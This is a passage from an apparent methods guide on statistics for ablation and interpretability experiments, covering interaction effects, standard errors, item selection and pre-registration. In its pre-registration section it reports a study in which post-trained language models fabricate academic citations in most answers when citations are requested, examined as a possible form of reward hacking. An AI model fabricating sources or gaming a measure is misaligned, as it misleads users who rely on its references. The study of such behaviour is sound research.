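When the instruction was corrupted, the model normally wrote a chain that was also wrong, and it succeeded in 11.5% of attempts. It succeeded in 59.3% when Trinh and colleagues kept the corrupted instruction but gave the model the chain it would have written for the correct one.

The comparison between 59.3% and 11.5% was the study's only confirmatory test, specified before the researchers ran the condition with the supplied chain. Success rose on all ten tasks, by between 10 and 87 points. If the chain made no difference and each task were equally likely to go up or down, all ten would rise once in 1,024 times, which gives the reported p-value of 0.001. The 95% confidence interval for the average gain is 31.7 to 63.8 points. The robot's actions therefore depend on what the chain contains.

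Trinh and colleagues had also predicted that the correct chain would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of the intact model, but success stayed 38.0 points below. Their registered hypothesis was that the chain, not the instruction, determines which object the robot acts on. Under the plan, a remaining gap as large as the drop caused by corrupting the chain alone, 20.8 points, would falsify that hypothesis. They report it as falsified, although the chain still matters a great deal.

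The interaction is 47.8 − 20.8 = 27.0 points. Trinh and colleagues did not pre-register this contrast, and the figure is calculated only from their four averages. It suggests that the two texts partly substitute for each other, because an error in one does less harm when the other is right. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the rescue. The interaction is positive on seven of the ten tasks and ranges from −28 to 73 points, and a rough 95% interval based on the ten values is 3 to 51 points.

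The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. Corrupting the chain lowers the log-odds by 2.40 when the instruction is correct and by 2.42 when it is corrupted, so there is almost no interaction. On that scale, the instruction and the chain look like separate sources of evidence whose effects add up.

The cells don't form a perfectly clean factorial either. The model wrote its own chain and acted on it in one process in the cells with 97.3% and 11.5%. In the other two, Trinh and colleagues inserted a chain through a separate process, which also doubled the markers at its beginning and end. The interaction can be written as

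(76.5 + 59.3) − (97.3 + 11.5) = 27.0,

with the inserted chains in the first bracket and the model's own chains in the second. Any effect of insertion itself therefore goes straight into the interaction, and it counts twice. If insertion lowered success by 5 points in both cells, the interaction without that effect would be 37 points. To explain away all 27 points, insertion would have to raise success by an average of 13.5 points, which seems unlikely. Trinh and colleagues checked the process at only one moment of one task, where reinserting the model's own chain changed the first movement by up to 0.024, against a largest component of 0.092. They did not measure its effect on success.

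The same brackets also differ in whether the texts conflict. The instruction and the chain name different objects in the two cells with inserted chains, but agree in the other two. If conflict confuses the model regardless of what the texts say, it would lower the first bracket and make the interaction look smaller.

"Corrupted chain" also means different things in the two rows. With a correct instruction, Trinh and colleagues replaced the object names in the chain each time the model wrote one, and the replacements varied between attempts. With a corrupted instruction, the model wrote a new chain about the wrong object. Many replacement names referred to things that weren't in the scene. Trinh and colleagues inspected five attempts at turning on the stove. The robot succeeded in the three where the altered chain named an absent object and failed in the two where it named the cream cheese,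 which was present. Five attempts are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that how much a corrupted chain hurts performance depends on whether the robot can act on the error.

Trinh and colleagues suggest measuring the effect of insertion by reinserting the model's own chain over whole attempts. If this were done under both the correct and the corrupted instruction, all four cells would involve insertion, and the interaction would no longer include its effect.

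## Item selection, uncertainty and sample size

The rough interval for the robot's interaction ran from 3 to 51 points, even with 600 attempts in each cell. That interval treats the ten tasks as the sample, and ten is a small sample no matter how many times the robot attempts each one. The 32 points in the running example also need an interval, whose width depends on how the experimenter chose and counted the prompts.

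### Significant on one task but not on the other

Suppose an ablation lowers the score by 12 points on the step-dependent task and 8 on the matched task, and each loss has a standard error of 5 points. (The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate.) The first loss is 2.4 standard errors from zero (p = 0.016) and the second is 1.6 (p = 0.11). The difference between the losses is 4 points, with a standard error of √(5² + 5²), or 7.1 points, and a 95% confidence interval from −10 to 18. We therefore can't conclude that the ablation affected only the step-dependent task, and the matched task may well have had the larger loss.

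Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, counted how often researchers compare two effects by their significance levels instead of testing the interaction. They read 513 papers from five leading journals and found 157 in which this error was possible. Of these, 78 tested the interaction and 79 made the error. In about a third of the 79, the missing test would probably have supported the claim anyway. Among a further 120 papers in cellular and molecular neuroscience, at least 25 made the error and none used the correct test. Garcia-Sifuentes and Maney (2021), in *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences*, found a significant interaction in only 16 of 53 papers that claimed a treatment affected males and females differently.

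The mistake also occurs in research on language models. Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, discuss a study of why models predict text worse in languages like Finnish, which build long words from many parts. In models whose training data was adjusted for how many bytes each language needs, the gap between these languages and others was smaller and had a p-value of 0.077. The study concluded that the gap had gone and that the amount of data explained the original difference. But a p-value of 0.077 doesn't show that a gap has gone, and the vocabulary size and the set of languages had also changed. Poelman and colleagues suggest comparing pairs of models that differ only in the adjustment.

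*Value Entanglement*, a 2026 ablation study, uses a better comparison. It counted a change in a model's judgements as significant only if the judgements differed from those before the ablation and the change was larger than the change on control attributes.

### The standard error of the running example

An accuracy p from n independent prompts has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The difference-in-differences adds and subtracts four accuracies, so if the four are independent, their variances add up:

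(0.80 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.82 × 0.18 + 0.74 × 0.26) / 200 = 0.0037.

The standard error is the square root, 0.061, or about 6.1 points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives about 12 points, so the 95% interval for the estimate of 32 runs from about 20 to 44.

This calculation would be right if each cell had its own 200 prompts. But in the example, each prompt runs through both the intact and the damaged network, and a prompt that is easy for one is probably easy for the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference on each question when two models answer the same questions, because the shared difficulty then cancels out. The same reasoning applies to one model with and without an intervention.

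Let b be the share of prompts on which a right answer turned wrong, and c the share on which a wrong answer turned right. The loss is b − c, and its variance is

[b + c − (b − c)²] / n.

Suppose 80 of the 200 step-dependent answers turned wrong and none turned right. The estimate's precision then depends on how many answers changed in each direction to produce the matched task's 8-point drop.

| Matched answers that turned wrong | Matched answers that turned right | Standard error of the 32 points | 95% interval |
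|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 4.0 points | 24 to 40 |
| 43 | 27 | 5.4 points | 21 to 43 |

In the second row, the matched answers changed about as often as they would if the two runs were independent, so pairing adds no precision on that task. The four accuracies alone don't distinguish these cases, which is another reason to report how many answers changed in each direction.

The triple difference increases the standard error less than might be expected, because the shared intact runs cancel out. With the control accuracies of 76% and 78%, the unpaired standard error is 6.3 points, only slightly higher than for the plain difference-in-differences.

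A bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by resampling the data:

1. Draw 200 step-dependent prompts at random from the original 200, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep every prompt's results from all conditions together.
2. Do the same for the matched prompts.
3. Recompute the difference-in-differences.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

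If the experimenter wrote the prompts in pairs, one step-dependent and one matched, the first two steps of the bootstrap should draw whole pairs. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average over many questions, where the formula works just as well. The bootstrap is more useful for estimates without a simple formula, such as the excess in log accuracy from the section on parallel trends.

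### What counts as a unit

Both methods assume that the prompts are independent. This assumption fails if the experimenter produced 200 prompts by putting different animals into 10 sentence templates, because one template might be awkward enough that any disturbance spoils all 20 of its prompts.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect with GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with many variants of each template. When a small mathematics model answered one problem from each of 100 templates, the standard deviation of its score over repeated draws was 2.7 points. When it answered 10 variants of each of 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The 95% intervals that treated the problems as independent were about equally wide in both cases, but with 10 templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

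The usual correction multiplies the variance by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between two prompts from the same template. In the running example, ρ should be the correlation between losses, not between scores, because a template that is easy in both conditions cancels out. If ρ is 0.3 and each template supplies 20 prompts, the design effect is 6.7, and the 200 prompts are worth about 30 independent ones. The paired standard error rises from 4.0 to 10.3 points, and the interval widens to between 12 and 52.

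Resampling whole templates is the bootstrap version of this correction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions, keeping all the paraphrases of each question together. The method needs a reasonable number of templates. In Qiu's test with 10 templates, it raised interval coverage from 51% to only 85%. On a set of programming tasks drawn from two software projects, resampling the projects gave 53% coverage. With a single project, coverage was zero because every resample contains the same project, so the interval has no width. Qiu got much closer to 95% by estimating ρ from other data, such as earlier results on the same benchmark, and widening the ordinary interval accordingly.

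Templates are only one possible unit.

| What the experimenter resamples | What the interval allows one to generalise to |
|---|---|
| The model's sampled answers | New answers from the same model to the same prompts |
| Prompts | New prompts from the same templates |
| Templates or families of prompts | New ways of posing the same task |
| Random control components | Other controls chosen in the same way |
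| Training seeds | Retrained copies of the same model |
| Models | Other models of the kind sampled |

An interval computed by resampling only the prompts applies to one model, one ablation and one set of templates. That's often enough, since the claim may concern only that model. But for a claim about language models in general, the sample size is the number of models tested, which is one even if that model was given 10,000 prompts.

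Models that choose their words at random add noise of their own. If a model answers each question K times, Miller gives the variance of the average score as

[Var(x) + E(σ²)/K] / n,

where x is the model's chance of answering a given question correctly and σ² is the variance of a single answer. In Miller's example, where x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, four answers per question halve the variance, but no number of answers can remove more than two thirds of it. The remaining third comes from the choice of questions. So 200 prompts with four answers each are still 200 prompts, and counting them as 800 would make the interval too narrow.

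A training seed sets the random numbers used to train a network, including its starting weights. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) released many versions of one language model, each trained from a different seed, along with a bootstrap that resamples both seeds and test examples. Varying the seed matters for a claim that a training procedure produces a "spider" component, because another seed might put the step elsewhere or not produce it at all.

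Averages across models are harder to interpret than changes within a model, because models differ in output style and in which examples qualify for the test. For this reason, *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) treats the change within each model, on the same examples, as its main result and uses averages across models only as a description. With three or four models, listing each model's estimate is more informative than computing an interval for the average.

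Some choices, such as the prompt format or the grading program, stay fixed throughout an experiment. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that the variance from such choices doesn't shrink as the number of items grows. Adding items therefore narrows the interval around a result that might have been different with another prompt format. The difference-in-differences removes a format's effect if that effect is the same in all four cells, but not if the format changes how much damage the ablation does.

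### Why an interaction needs more data

The main effect of the intervention is the average of the two losses, and the interaction is the difference between them. If the losses have variances V1 and V2, the main effect has variance (V1 + V2)/4 and the interaction has variance V1 + V2. The interaction's standard error is therefore twice as large, at 6.1 points in the unpaired example against 3.0 for the main effect. Pairing the two runs of each prompt lowers both standard errors but leaves their ratio at two, as long as the two tasks use unrelated prompts.

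Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, combines this with a guess that the interaction is half as large as the main effect. With twice the standard error, the interaction is then only a quarter as many standard errors from zero. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so reaching the same precision relative to the effect takes 4², or 16, times the data. The factor is lower when the interaction is larger. The first three rows below use Gelman's examples, and the last uses the running example.

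| Losses on the two tasks | Main effect | Interaction | Data needed, relative to the main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and 15 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| 30 and 10 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 40 and 0 | 20 | 40 | The same |
| 40 and 8 | 24 | 32 | 2.25 times |

An experimenter looking for an intermediate step hopes for the third row, so 16 is too pessimistic if the step is real and the intervention is precise. But 16 is about right if intervening on a component harms most tasks and harms one of them somewhat more, as with many of the circuits that Li and Subramani tested.

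Power is the probability that a study finds a significant result when the effect is real. In the first row, an experiment with 80% power for the main effect has 10% power for the interaction. The interaction estimates that reach significance are then more than three times too large on average, because only estimates with unusually large errors reach it. A small study that reports a significant interaction may therefore get the sign right but badly overestimate the size.

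Experimenters often start with the step-dependent task and add the matched task later. The research methods blog Data Colada calculates that if the first experiment had 80% power and the second uses as many items per cell, the second has 51% power to detect the interaction, even if the intervention has no effect on the new task. If the intervention lowers performance on the new task by 30% as much as on the first, every cell needs four times as many items to keep 80% power. An experiment that began with a total of 100 items in two cells would then need 800 in four.

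80% power requires a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors. With 200 prompts per task and a paired standard error of 4.0 points, this means a difference-in-differences of about 11 points. Detecting a 5-point effect would take about 1,000 prompts per task if the answers changed at similar rates.

### No significant loss is not the same as no loss

The matched task in the running example lost 8 points. Without pairing, the standard error of this loss is 4.1 points and the p-value is 0.052, so the loss isn't significant at the usual threshold. But the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 16 points, and a loss of 16 would lower the difference-in-differences from 32 points to 24. *Interaction effect*, a guide to analysing factorial experiments, points out that a p-value above 0.05 in the control condition doesn't show that nothing happened there. If 16 answers changed from right to wrong and none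 changed from wrong to right, a paired test of the same data gives a loss more than four standard errors from zero.

To show that a loss is negligible, the experimenter needs an equivalence test. The experimenter first sets a bound, the smallest change that would matter, such as 5 points in either direction. They then test whether the data rule out a loss of 5 points or more, and separately whether the data rule out a gain of 5 points or more. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the loss is equivalent to zero within the bound. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely between −5 and 5.

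Suppose that on another matched task, 6 of 200 answers turn wrong and 4 turn right. The loss is 1 point, its standard error is 1.6, and the 90% interval runs from −1.6 to 3.6, so the task passes. The running example fails because its estimate of 8 points is outside the bound. A small experiment also fails, even with a loss of exactly zero, if its interval extends past the bound. This is desirable because with a significance test, a small experiment could easily find "no effect".

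*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* fixes its equivalence bounds in advance. Otherwise a researcher could look at the interval and choose a bound just outside it.

The difference-in-differences subtracts the matched loss, so that loss doesn't need to be zero. Equivalence tests matter for claims that other abilities survived an ablation, and for the control intervention. In the running example, the control intervention's difference-in-differences was zero, but the unpaired 95% interval runs from −11 to 11, so the result only weakly supports parallel trends.

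### Items chosen for their scores

Experimenters often keep only the items that the intact model answered correctly, which is reasonable because a model can't lose an ability it never had. This selection sets intact accuracy to 100% by construction, so chance can only lower accuracy from there.

Suppose a model samples its answers and scores 80% on both tasks. On the step-dependent task, it has an 80% chance of answering each prompt correctly. On the matched task, it always gets the same 80% of prompts right. The experimenter keeps only the prompts the model answered correctly, then applies an ablation that has no effect. The model now scores 80% on the remaining step-dependent prompts and 100% on the remaining matched ones. The difference-in-differences is 20 points, all of it due to noise. This is regression to the mean, which occurs because items selected for high scores include some that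 scored high by chance, and these tend to score lower when tested again.

Rerunning a model that always picks its most likely answer wouldn't reveal the problem, because the answers would be the same. But an ablation usually shifts many borderline answers, some towards right and others towards wrong. If the experimenter has kept only the prompts the model first answered correctly, they count the answers that turn wrong but have discarded those that could have turned right. The two versions of the running example therefore give different estimates on the selected prompts, even though they give the same estimate on the full set.

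| | Loss on all 200 prompts | Loss on prompts the intact model got right |
|---|---|---|
| Step-dependent task (80 turn wrong, none turn right) | 40 points | 50 points |
| Matched task, if 16 turn wrong and none turn right | 8 points | 10 points |
| Matched task, if 43 turn wrong and 27 turn right | 8 points | 26 points |

After selection, the difference-in-differences is 40 points in one version and 24 in the other, instead of 32 in both, so selection can bias the estimate upward or downward.

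The remedy is to run the intact model twice, using the first run to choose the prompts and the second to measure intact accuracy. In the example where the ablation has no effect, the intact model scores 80% and 100% on the second run, the same as in the ablated runs, so the estimate is correctly zero. If the model's answers don't vary between runs, the two runs can use different wordings of each question. Prompts that the model gets wrong on the second run have to stay in, because removing them would bring the bias back. The same precaution applies when the experimenter chooses individual prompts to match two tasks on intact accuracy.

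A control intervention on the same selected items also helps, because regression to the mean affects both interventions. In the experiment on naming and avoiding a country, the researchers kept 63 items on which the intact model did well at both tasks. Disturbing the implied country did more harm than disturbing another country on these same items, and selection alone can't easily explain that difference.

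Selecting components by their estimated effects causes regression to the mean, just as selecting items does. If none of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small had any real effect, and each head's difference-in-differences were estimated independently with a standard error of 4 points, the largest estimate would still average about 10 points. Huang avoided this bias by choosing the heads on half the prompts and measuring their effect on the other half.

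Selecting on the ablated model's results is worse, because it removes part of the effect. Suppose the ablation turns 80 step-dependent answers wrong, 60 of those answers contain no number, and the experimenter drops their prompts as formatting failures. Of the remaining 140 prompts, the intact model gets 100 right and the ablated model 80, so the loss falls from 40 to 14 points and the difference-in-differences from 32 to 6. A second run wouldn't help, because the ablation would probably cause the same failures. The experimenter can avoid the problem by counting these failures as wrong answers, or by excluding prompts only for reasons the ablation can't affect, such as a spelling mistake in the prompt.

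Economists call variables like this bad controls. Caetano, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"*, give the example of how losing a job affects earnings. Pay may follow different trends in different occupations, so there is reason to compare workers in similar ones. But losing a job can also push someone into a lower-paid occupation, and comparing workers by the occupation they ended up in misses that part of the lost earnings. Under certain conditions, the researcher can use the occupation from before the job loss instead. The equivalent in a network experiment is to group or select prompts by a separate intact run.

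### Testing the method on a network with nothing to find

These calculations measure how much an estimate would vary with other data, but not whether the method would also find something in a network without the mechanism. In 2009, researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations, and found "active" regions using the standard analysis of the time. They had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports similar results from neural networks with random weights.

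The paper's test is to run the whole analysis on B networks without the mechanism, and count how many do at least as well as the trained one. The p-value is

(1 + number of null results at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1).

With 20 null networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. Huang's p-value of 0.078 from 1,000 draws of random heads fits the same formula, since 78/1,001 is about 0.078.

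The paper applied the test to probes, using 100 randomised networks for each of three kinds of information.

| What the probe had to recover | Trained network against guessing | Trained network against randomised networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | Every layer of BERT does better | No layer is significantly better |
| The part of speech of each word | Much better | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
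| The location of a named place | Much better, even before the first layer | Significantly better by the last layers |

(BERT is an older language model. The location test used a different model, Pythia-160M, and kept its trained word representations while randomising the layers after them.)

A random network does well because the words carry a lot of information, much of which survives random layers. Random guessing is therefore the wrong baseline for a claim about what a trained network computes. But the film-review result doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment. BERT's advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and a non-significant difference doesn't establish that there is no difference, here or on a matched task.

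These experiments used probes, and fully random networks are less useful for a difference-in-differences. Such networks couldn't answer questions about spiders even before the ablation, so the ablation couldn't lower their accuracy. The paper also lists milder nulls, including networks with only one block randomised, partly trained networks and shuffled labels. Shuffled labels suit a search for components. The experimenter keeps the trained network, randomly reassigns the labels "step-dependent" and "matched" among the prompts, and repeats the whole search. If searches on shuffled labels often end with a difference-in-differences of 30 points, finding 32 with the real labels is weak evidence of a real effect.

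## Fixing the contrast before the data are seen

Shuffling the labels measures how often an automated search finds a large contrast by chance, but it can't account for choices the experimenter makes by hand after seeing the results. The six accuracies in the running example allow at least three contrasts: the loss on the two-hop task, the difference-in-differences and the triple difference. The experimenter can compute each on three scales, with or without the prompts the intact model got wrong. That makes at least 18 defensible headline results.

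Pre-registration removes this choice. Before seeing the data, the experimenter writes the hypothesis, the contrast and the decision rule into a dated record that nobody can alter afterwards.

### What the record contains

Here is a short specimen for the two-hop experiment. The numerical limits are judgements, and another experimenter could reasonably choose others.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Two-hop questions depend on a bridge entity that the target component supplies |
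| Step-dependent task | Two-hop questions, such as the number of legs on the animal that spins webs |
| Matched task | Two unrelated recalls, such as the wheels on a tricycle and the sides of a hexagon; the model scores only if both are right |
| Target intervention | Replace the component's output with its mean over 1,000 other prompts |
| Control intervention | Shuffle the entries of that change and apply it in the same place; average over ten shuffles |
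| Primary contrast | Loss on the two-hop task minus loss on the matched task, both measured from the intact condition; predicted sign positive |
| Metric and scale | Accuracy in percentage points; log-odds reported too, but with no say in the verdict |
| Exclusions | Duplicate or misspelled prompts, removed before any run; an answer without a number counts as wrong |
| Sample size | 400 separately written prompts per task; no analysis until all have run |
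| Smallest effect that counts | 10 points |
| Validity checks | Intact accuracy between 70% and 95% on both tasks; replacing the component's output with itself changes no answer; ablating the component's whole layer costs each task at least 20 points |

The rows on tasks and interventions specify what each cell is for. Zhu and Wang (2026) did this in *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models*, a protocol published before any results. They plan to cross the language of a question with the language the model writes its reasoning in, for English and seven other languages. They define the effect of the question's language as the difference between two cells with the same reasoning language, and the effect of the reasoning's language as the difference between two cells with the same question language. The plan starts from 240 problems and 47,520 runs, which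 would offer many other differences to choose from after the results were in.

When a model reasons in a different language from the one it was told to use, Zhu and Wang will leave the run in its assigned cell, because moving it would sort runs by something the instruction affects. The specimen counts answers without a number as wrong for the same reason.

The plan needs to specify the scale because it can change how large an interaction looks. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, asked twelve language models 900 questions, with and without a request for at least two academic citations. Some were base models, trained only to predict text, and others had been post-trained to act as assistants. The outcome was the share of answers with a fabricated citation, averaged with a statistical model.

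| | Plain question | Citations requested | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The interaction is 47.8 points, above the registered minimum of 10, and its odds ratio is 101.6. When Naboulsi added three more models, the interaction fell only to 41.5 points, but the odds ratio fell to 6.75. The original base models almost never fabricated a citation when asked for one, which inflated the first odds ratio. Naboulsi had registered a test in log-odds and a minimum size in points, so neither figure could replace the other once the results were known.

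The table also shows why the specimen has to cover the case where the matched task improves. About a sixth of the 47.8 points comes from the base models, which mostly stopped citing anything when asked for citations.

Under an earlier draft of the plan, Naboulsi would have reported whichever of two codings of the training stages gave a significant result. Having two chances to pass a test at the 5% level raises the false-positive rate to roughly 9.75%. The registered version required both codings to give a significant result.

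### Enough data for either answer

The specimen uses 400 prompts per task, twice as many as the running example, so that the experiment can support a null conclusion as well as a positive one. With 200 prompts per task, the standard error was 4.0 points, and a 95% interval extended about 7.8 points either side of the estimate. If the true contrast were zero, that interval would fall entirely within 10 points of zero only about 41% of the time. With 400 prompts, the standard error falls to about 2.8 points and that chance rises to about 88%. The larger sample also gives an 80% chance of an estimate of at least 10 points if the true contrast is a little over 12.

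The number of models can matter as much as the number of prompts. Naboulsi had also predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most on questions about real but obscure work. The registered plan called for 23 models, which would have given 97.5% power to detect this, but the study ran only twelve, which reduced the power to 73%. The test found no such pattern, but at that power a null result is only weak evidence against the prediction.

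Naboulsi discovered the shortfall only after seeing the null result. Adding data at that point can easily become a search for a significant result. To avoid this, Naboulsi named three of the missing models in advance, justified the number by the registered 80% power requirement, and committed to reporting the result either way. Power rose to 83%, and the result was null again, with an estimate slightly in the opposite direction. The second null is more informative than the first, although power was still only 69% at the strictest threshold possible under the correction for multiple tests.

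### A conclusion for every outcome

The experimenter should write the possible conclusions before knowing which one will apply. In the specimen, the contrast is positive if the estimate is at least 10 points, its 95% interval excludes zero, and the score on the two-hop task falls by at least 10 points. It is negative if the estimate is −10 or lower and the interval excludes zero. It is null if the whole interval lies between −10 and 10. Any other result is inconclusive, and the experimenter reports the interval without a verdict.

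The matched task counts as disturbed if its accuracy changes by 10 points or more in either direction. The control intervention counts as harmless if its own difference-in-differences is between −10 and 10. It can lower accuracy on both tasks, as long as the two drops are similar.

| Contrast | Matched task | Conclusion if the control is harmless | Conclusion if the control is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
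| Positive | Undisturbed | Supported: the two-hop task needs something from this component that the matched task can do without | Not supported: general damage may affect the tasks unequally |
| Positive | Disturbed | Not supported: the intervention also affects a task without the step, so the extra loss may have another cause | Not supported: general damage may explain both losses |
| Null | Undisturbed | Not supported: any extra loss is under 10 points, though a backup may supply the step | No verdict: unequal general damage may hide an effect |
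| Null | Disturbed | Not supported: the intervention affects both tasks about equally | No verdict: unequal general damage may hide an effect |
| Negative | Undisturbed | Contradicted: the two-hop task does better without the component | Not supported: unequal general damage may explain the sign |
| Negative | Disturbed | Contradicted: the two-hop task comes off better than the matched task | Not supported: unequal general damage may explain the sign |

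Only one of the twelve outcomes supports the hypothesis. The running example would be in that cell, with a contrast of 32 points, a loss of 8 on the matched task, and a difference-in-differences of zero for the control. Showing that the missing information was "spider" would still require a concept swap.

Some of these rules are stricter than they need to be. If the control's difference-in-differences were 12 points and the target's were 40, many people would subtract 12 from 40 and accept the remaining 28 as evidence. An experimenter who wants to do that can register the triple difference as the primary contrast. Registration rules out starting with the simple difference-in-differences and switching to the triple difference once the control turns out to be harmful.

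### Repairing a rule that left out one sign

Naboulsi's plan originally had a gap of this kind. Asking for citations might cause more fabrication only because it leads to longer answers, which have more room for citations. A control prompt therefore asked for at least three substantial paragraphs without mentioning sources. The deciding quantity was post-trained models' fabrication rate with the citation request minus their rate with the length request.

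The plan, which Naboulsi registered publicly on 27 May 2026, gave one conclusion for a difference of at least +5 points and another for a difference between −5 and +5, but none for a difference of −5 or below. A pilot on one commercial model then made that last outcome look likely. Compared with the plain question, the length request multiplied the odds of fabrication by 6.25, while the citation request multiplied them by 2.79.

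Under Naboulsi's first draft of a repair, no result could have counted against the hypothesis. A positive difference would confirm it, a small one would leave it open, and a negative one would be evidence of a broader kind of reward hacking (scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for). The draft was rejected for this reason in two rounds of critical review. In the final version, dated 15 June, a difference of −5 points or below explicitly counts against the claim that citation requests matter in themselves, and a difference within 5 points of zero means "not supported".

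The repair also had to specify how to calculate the difference. On the pilot data, the difference was about −2 points when averaged with the statistical model but about −7 when computed from the raw rates, so the same answers would have led to different conclusions. Naboulsi chose the model-based figure.

All this happened after the pilot but before the main experiment had produced any result for this contrast. The main result was +28.4 points, or +12.6 with the originally registered way of checking citations, so the rule for negative differences was never used. The repair still improved the test, because Naboulsi could no longer have chosen how to interpret a result of −7 after seeing it.

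### One verdict from four comparisons

When a hypothesis needs more than one comparison, the record has to include the rule for combining them. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) studied whether a language model that chooses between two paths represents the path it rejects. The model read the rules of a small maze and answered A or B. Sion used a probe to identify the second state on the rejected path from the activations just before the answer. The probe had six candidates and had to be right in both of two related mazes, so random guessing would succeed in 1/36 of cases (2.8%).

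The probe had to beat four simpler methods. Under the registered criterion, the lower end of the 95% interval had to be above zero in all four comparisons.

| Simpler method | Its accuracy | Probe minus method | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average word representations of the prompt | 0.0% | +2.0 points | 0.7 to 3.8 |
| Probe trained on scrambled answers | 2.0% | 0.0 points | −2.1 to 2.0 |
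| Seven features of the text plus the model's choice | 19.5% | −17.4 points | −22.0 to −12.9 |
| Elimination, after locating the other states | about 2.0% | +0.1 points | −1.6 to 2.0 |

One comparison succeeded and three failed, so the verdict was "not met". In the first row, the probe beat a baseline only because that baseline was never right. The probe's own accuracy was 2.0%, slightly below random guessing. Without the rule, a researcher could have reported that row as a significant advantage over the baseline.

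Requiring every comparison to succeed protects against picking the best one, but it lowers power. If each of four independent comparisons had an 80% chance of succeeding, all four would succeed only 41% of the time. The specimen avoids this loss of power by having a single primary contrast.

A rule fixed in advance can still be wrong. In a later experiment, Sion used pairs of mazes in which the correct one of two answers switched from one maze to the other. The original rule put the chance of guessing both right at 25%. But a probe that always gives opposite answers in the two mazes gets either both right or both wrong, so it succeeds 50% of the time even with no information about the correct answer. In simulations, such a probe passed the rule every time. Before recording any activations, Sion replaced the rule with a test of accuracy on single mazes, which gave false positives in about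 2% of simulations. An experimenter can check the specimen in the same way by running it on simulated data with no effect.

### Checks that can stop the experiment

The last row of the specimen lists conditions that must hold before anyone interprets the contrast, and these conditions are useful only if failing them has a consequence.

Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, planned to test whether a model uses similar internal changes for the same operation on different symbols. Shan would take the difference in activations between "previous" and "next" for numbers, add it to a run about letters, and see whether the answer moved from the next letter to the previous one. Shan first screened the model's ordinary answers on 720 prompts. The model got 60.6% exactly right, and only 11 of the 36 groups of prompts passed, so Shan didn't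 run the planned intervention.

If a model can't name the next letter, there is no correct answer for an intervention to change. Stopping also let Shan redesign the tasks before seeing any intervention results. Under the new plan, Shan would measure an operation only if the model answered at least 14 of 16 prompts correctly in each of the four relevant cells. The correction for multiple tests still counted all 36 candidates, including those that failed this requirement, so screening them out couldn't make the remaining tests easier to pass.

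Sion used a similar check. The first model it tried chose correctly in only 9 of 16 simple mazes, below the required 70%, so Sion tested no hypotheses on it. The later experiment also had a positive control, a simpler item that the probe should be able to read. At first the probe identified this item in only 39.9% of cases, against a requirement of 80%, so its failure to read the rejected path counted as inconclusive rather than as evidence that the model didn't represent the path. With more training data and a better layer, the probe passed the positive control at 88.6% but still read the rejected path only 52.1% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The second null result is more informative about the model because the probe had passed the positive control.

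Passing a check on pilot data isn't enough. Naboulsi used an automated verifier to decide whether citations were real, and registered that an error rate above 8% among those it accepted would require a correction. The rate was 4.3% in the pilot, but a blind check of the main data found that 8 of 20 accepted citations were fabricated. Naboulsi had 6,852 citations judged again and reported the results with and without the correction. The conclusions were the same.

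A check must also be able to fail. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four numerical thresholds for an explanation of how a small transformer works. One was a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of patching each component. The planned prediction method gave correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 in five networks. McCann replaced it with one whose predictions must equal the measured effects mathematically, apart from small numerical errors, and the correlation rose above 0.9995.

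The threshold stayed the same, but passing it no longer provided evidence for the explanation. McCann acknowledges this and treats the result as a check on the code. The same test across separately trained networks could fail, and did, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.69. For the specimen, checking that the ablation changes the component's output would also be uninformative. Ablating the whole layer could fail to lower accuracy, and in that case a null contrast would provide little evidence about the component.

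### Objections, and what answers them

Pre-registration developed in fields where collecting data again is slow or impossible. It is still useful for experiments on a saved model, which anyone can rerun, because rerunning the same prompts on the same model reproduces the same chance errors. Shan repeated the successful intervention with a second software package and obtained identical estimates, intervals and p-values for all twelve registered measures. This is good evidence against a bug in either package, but it does not show whether the effect would appear with other items.

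Cheap reruns make the problem worse in one respect, because an experimenter can try every contrast in an afternoon and then register the best. Sion reports a cloud cost of about $4.24 for the whole series of experiments. To prevent this, the plan should require prompts that didn't exist when the experimenter wrote it. If a program generates the prompts, the plan can include the program and set its random seed to a public value that isn't yet known, such as the next week's lottery numbers.

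Some tasks have too few items for this. Shan's domains contained 16 symbols each, and the development and confirmation data for the successful candidate both covered all 16, so the confirmation couldn't test new symbols.

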